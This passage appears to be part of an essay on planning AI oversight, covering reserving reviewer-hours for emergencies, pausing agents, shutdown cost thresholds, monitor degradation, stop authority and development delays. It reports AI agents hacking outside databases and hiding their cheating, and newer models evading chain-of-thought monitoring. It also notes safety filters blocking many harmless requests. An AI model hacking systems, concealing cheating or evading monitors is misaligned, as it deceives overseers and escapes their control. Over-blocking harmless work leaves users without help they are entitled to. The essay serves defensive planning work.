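A developer can use the airlines' rule for protecting seats to decide how many reviewer-hours to reserve for emergencies. Suppose it has 100 reviewer-hours a week, and an hour of expert attention in an emergency is worth 200 hours of ordinary review. In any week, the chance of an emergency that needs at least 10 hours is 2 per cent, at least 20 hours 1 per cent, and at least 40 hours 0.3 per cent. An hour is then worth reserving if the chance of needing it is above 1 in 200, or 0.5 per cent.

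The tenth hour is worth 200 × 0.02 = 4 ordinary hours and the twentieth is worth 2, so both pass. The fortieth is worth only 0.6. If we value every hour in a block at the chance of needing the whole block, the totals are:

| Hours held in reserve | Expected value, in ordinary hours | Ordinary hours given up | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 10 | 30 |
| 20 | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| 40 | 72 | 40 | 32 |

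The developer should protect 20 hours but not 40. The chance passes 0.5 per cent somewhere between the two, so the best number is probably somewhat above 20, but nobody knows such probabilities well enough to find it exactly.

These figures assume that a reviewer doing ordinary work would be no help in an emergency. If the developer can recall reviewers at once, holding them idle adds nothing and the reserve should be zero. Most real cases lie in between. Suppose an hour of help loses value steadily and is worthless after 12 hours, roughly the time OpenAI's agents needed at Hugging Face. Reviewers who take three hours to arrive have lost a quarter of their value, and those who take six have lost half. The reserve should then be:

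| Time needed to recall reviewers | Hours to hold in reserve |
|---|---|
| Less than 3 hours | None |
| 3 to 6 hours | 10 |
| More than 6 hours | 20 |

A developer can therefore recall reviewers faster instead of keeping some idle. It might pay people to stay near a computer at weekends, or give them access to the relevant records in advance. This is probably cheaper than leaving a fifth of the team unused. It also provides cover on a Saturday night, when 20 spare weekday hours are no use even though they count towards the weekly total.

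Recalling reviewers for an emergency leaves their ordinary work undone, and the agents they were watching may still be running. A developer could pause those agents until the reviewers return. Otherwise, a second problem could grow unseen while everyone is dealing with the first. Pausing reduces output somewhat, but only in the roughly one week a year when an emergency of at least 10 hours occurs.

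The chances also change when a new model arrives. If they triple during its first two weeks, the fortieth hour becomes worth 1.8 ordinary hours and should be kept in reserve. With a new model every six weeks, the developer would hold 40 hours for two weeks and 20 for the next four, or about 27 on average. A fixed reserve of 27 would use about as many hours overall but be too small during the first two weeks, when the danger is greatest.

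In a normal week with slow recall, this leaves 80 hours for ordinary review. Under the earlier square-root example, 64 of those would go to high-access agents and 16 to the rest. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a developer can combine broad monitoring, concentration and a reserve rather than choosing one. The share each gets depends on quantities the developer can at least try to estimate, above all the recall time.

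### Costs, disruption and weaker monitors

Safeguards get in the way of legitimate work. Amodei describes this in a reply to a critic, which thezvi reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Anthropic wants to miss almost no attempts to misuse its models for biological weapons, so its filters also block a significant number of harmless requests. Biologists joke about how restrictive the filters are, and competitors use this to win customers. Anthropic also had its powerful Mythos-class models in February but did not release them generally until June. Amodei thinks Anthropic probably gave up much of a lead of several months by waiting, but the delay let many companies secure their systems first.

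These are defences against human misuse, and monitoring an agent for dangerous behaviour need not block anything. But the same trade-off arises once an alarm pauses the agent's work, which is a good reason to use the strictest measures only where an agent has dangerous access. A developer that loses customers through caution also has a reason to relax after a quiet year, when nobody can point to a disaster that the caution prevented.

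Some sceptics think the whole discussion exaggerates the threat. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* sees little evidence that the agents in the Hugging Face case acted of their own volition. Drawing on experience with environmental debates, it argues that new risks usually resemble old ones, and that the necessary measures are closer at hand and less sweeping than either side claims. But it accepts that the agents hacked outside databases and hid their cheating, and defending against this doesn't require deciding whether they acted of their own volition. The argument is stronger against the most drastic emergency plans than against restricting access, which is ordinary computer security.

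Emergency shutdowns can do great harm. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that losing digital networks could break supply chains, and that losing power could cut off life-support equipment. A shutdown is justified when the harm it would prevent, multiplied by the probability that the danger is real, at least equals its cost. If pausing one evaluation costs $50,000 and could prevent $10 million of harm, a probability of 0.5 per cent is enough. If closing a regional network costs $5 billion and could prevent $10 billion of harm, officials should be at least 50 per cent sure that the danger is real.

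Preparation lowers this threshold. If backup power and food stocks cut the cost of the network shutdown to $2.5 billion, officials could justify it at 25 per cent. They could then act much sooner, since certainty usually comes late. Gruetzemacher similarly argues that resilience makes leaders more likely to authorise drastic measures, because they know the damage will be manageable. Backup power is also useful in storms, so it is easier to defend in a budget than a tool for AI emergencies alone.

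The most serious objection is that monitors may stop working well. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*). OpenAI found that its newest model was better than the previous one at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. METR concluded, partly from examples withheld from the public version of Anthropic's risk report, that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

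This is an argument for prevention, but monitoring is still worth keeping because it catches many problems, including accidents in which no system is trying to hide anything. A developer can't assume that a monitor which caught 95 per cent of test cases with the last model will do so with the next, so it should measure the rate again for each model by inserting known cases. At five minutes a case, reviewing 50 of them takes about four hours of a 100-hour week. If the rate falls, the developer should reduce the model's permissions until the monitor improves. Such tests might also have exposed Anthropic's classifier gap long before eleven months had passed, if they had included the right kind of case.

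### Who can order a stop

Responders held in reserve are of little use if they have to wait for permission to act. Inside a company, managers can authorize them beforehand. Outsiders mostly have to rely on the company. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that leading developers signed an accord at the White House committing them to independent auditors, but that the oversight is still voluntary and the companies largely control what outsiders can see.

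Companies can also take back commitments. Nathan Calvin, the critic Amodei was replying to, points out that the third version of Anthropic's safety policy dropped its unilateral promises to slow down or stop if it could not show that the risks were acceptable. Amodei argues that the change was needed for flexibility, and a rigid trigger can indeed be badly wrong when the technology changes every few months. But the British government's Ten Year Rule was flexible too, and its annual reviews did not oblige anyone to act. A company could keep most of the flexibility by promising a short automatic pause, after which its leaders must decide openly whether to continue.

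In September 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would permanently outlaw AI too powerful for humans to control. It has not become law. The bill is a preventive measure, and whether officials could stop an ordinary commercial system during an incident is a separate question.

Amodei's outline for legislation comes closer to emergency authority. The government could block models it considered unsafe, and independent evaluators would work inside the companies, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Calvin criticized an earlier draft bill that Anthropic shared with Congress because it would have overridden parts of state law and seemed to set an enormously high bar for blocking a model. Amodei agreed that Anthropic could have handled the matter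 better.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, supports giving the government power to block models but expects disputed judgements, because nobody can yet measure the risks reliably. Judging the risks would be hardest in an emergency, when officials would have only hours to decide. A law could help by letting officials order a brief stop on modest evidence while requiring a fuller case for a long one. Current state laws in California and New York mainly require developers to publish safety plans and report incidents.

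### Buying time with a delay

A developer can also give its defences more time by slowing the threat's arrival. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. On 30 November, he announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment.

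If Anthropic needs to secure its computers before that particular model exists, the delay gives it the full six weeks. The rest of the world gains less, because it needs time before dangerous capabilities arrive, and other research at Anthropic continues during the delay. Lifland, who works at the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates that the delay postpones those capabilities by a median of only two to three days, although he thinks this is slightly too low. That is about 6 per cent of the six weeks.

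Waiting periods seem to do more. Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to develop more capable ones, and Amodei has suggested that a law could require 60 to 90 days. Lifland's model gives these median effects if such a wait applies throughout the coming period of rapid progress:

| Waiting period | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
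|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

The estimates are very uncertain, and the one for the longer period generously assumes that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. But the difference has a plausible explanation. When a training run is delayed, the best existing models can still be used to speed up research, whereas a waiting period delays the use of each new model.

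Waiting also gives reviewers time with a model before it begins to influence its successors. A team with 100 hours a week would have 200 hours in 14 days, and between about 860 and 1,290 in 60 to 90 days. That is enough to repeat the monitoring tests and correct the permissions, provided the reviewers are not still busy with the previous model. Lifland also values the 14-day experiment as practice. RAND's advice to hold regular exercises applies to slowing down as well, because a company that has never held back a model will probably struggle to do so for the first time in an emergency.

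Experts disagree about whether delays of this size are enough. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development and probably an international agreement, and he would prefer to pause AI research as soon as possible. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, thinks developers should probably slow down now, until they have the security, governance and risk management to brake later, when it matters most. His argument bears more directly on reserves because, under the timing rule, the ability to stop has its own rebuild time. A developer who starts to create it only after an alarm will be doing so while the harm is already under way.
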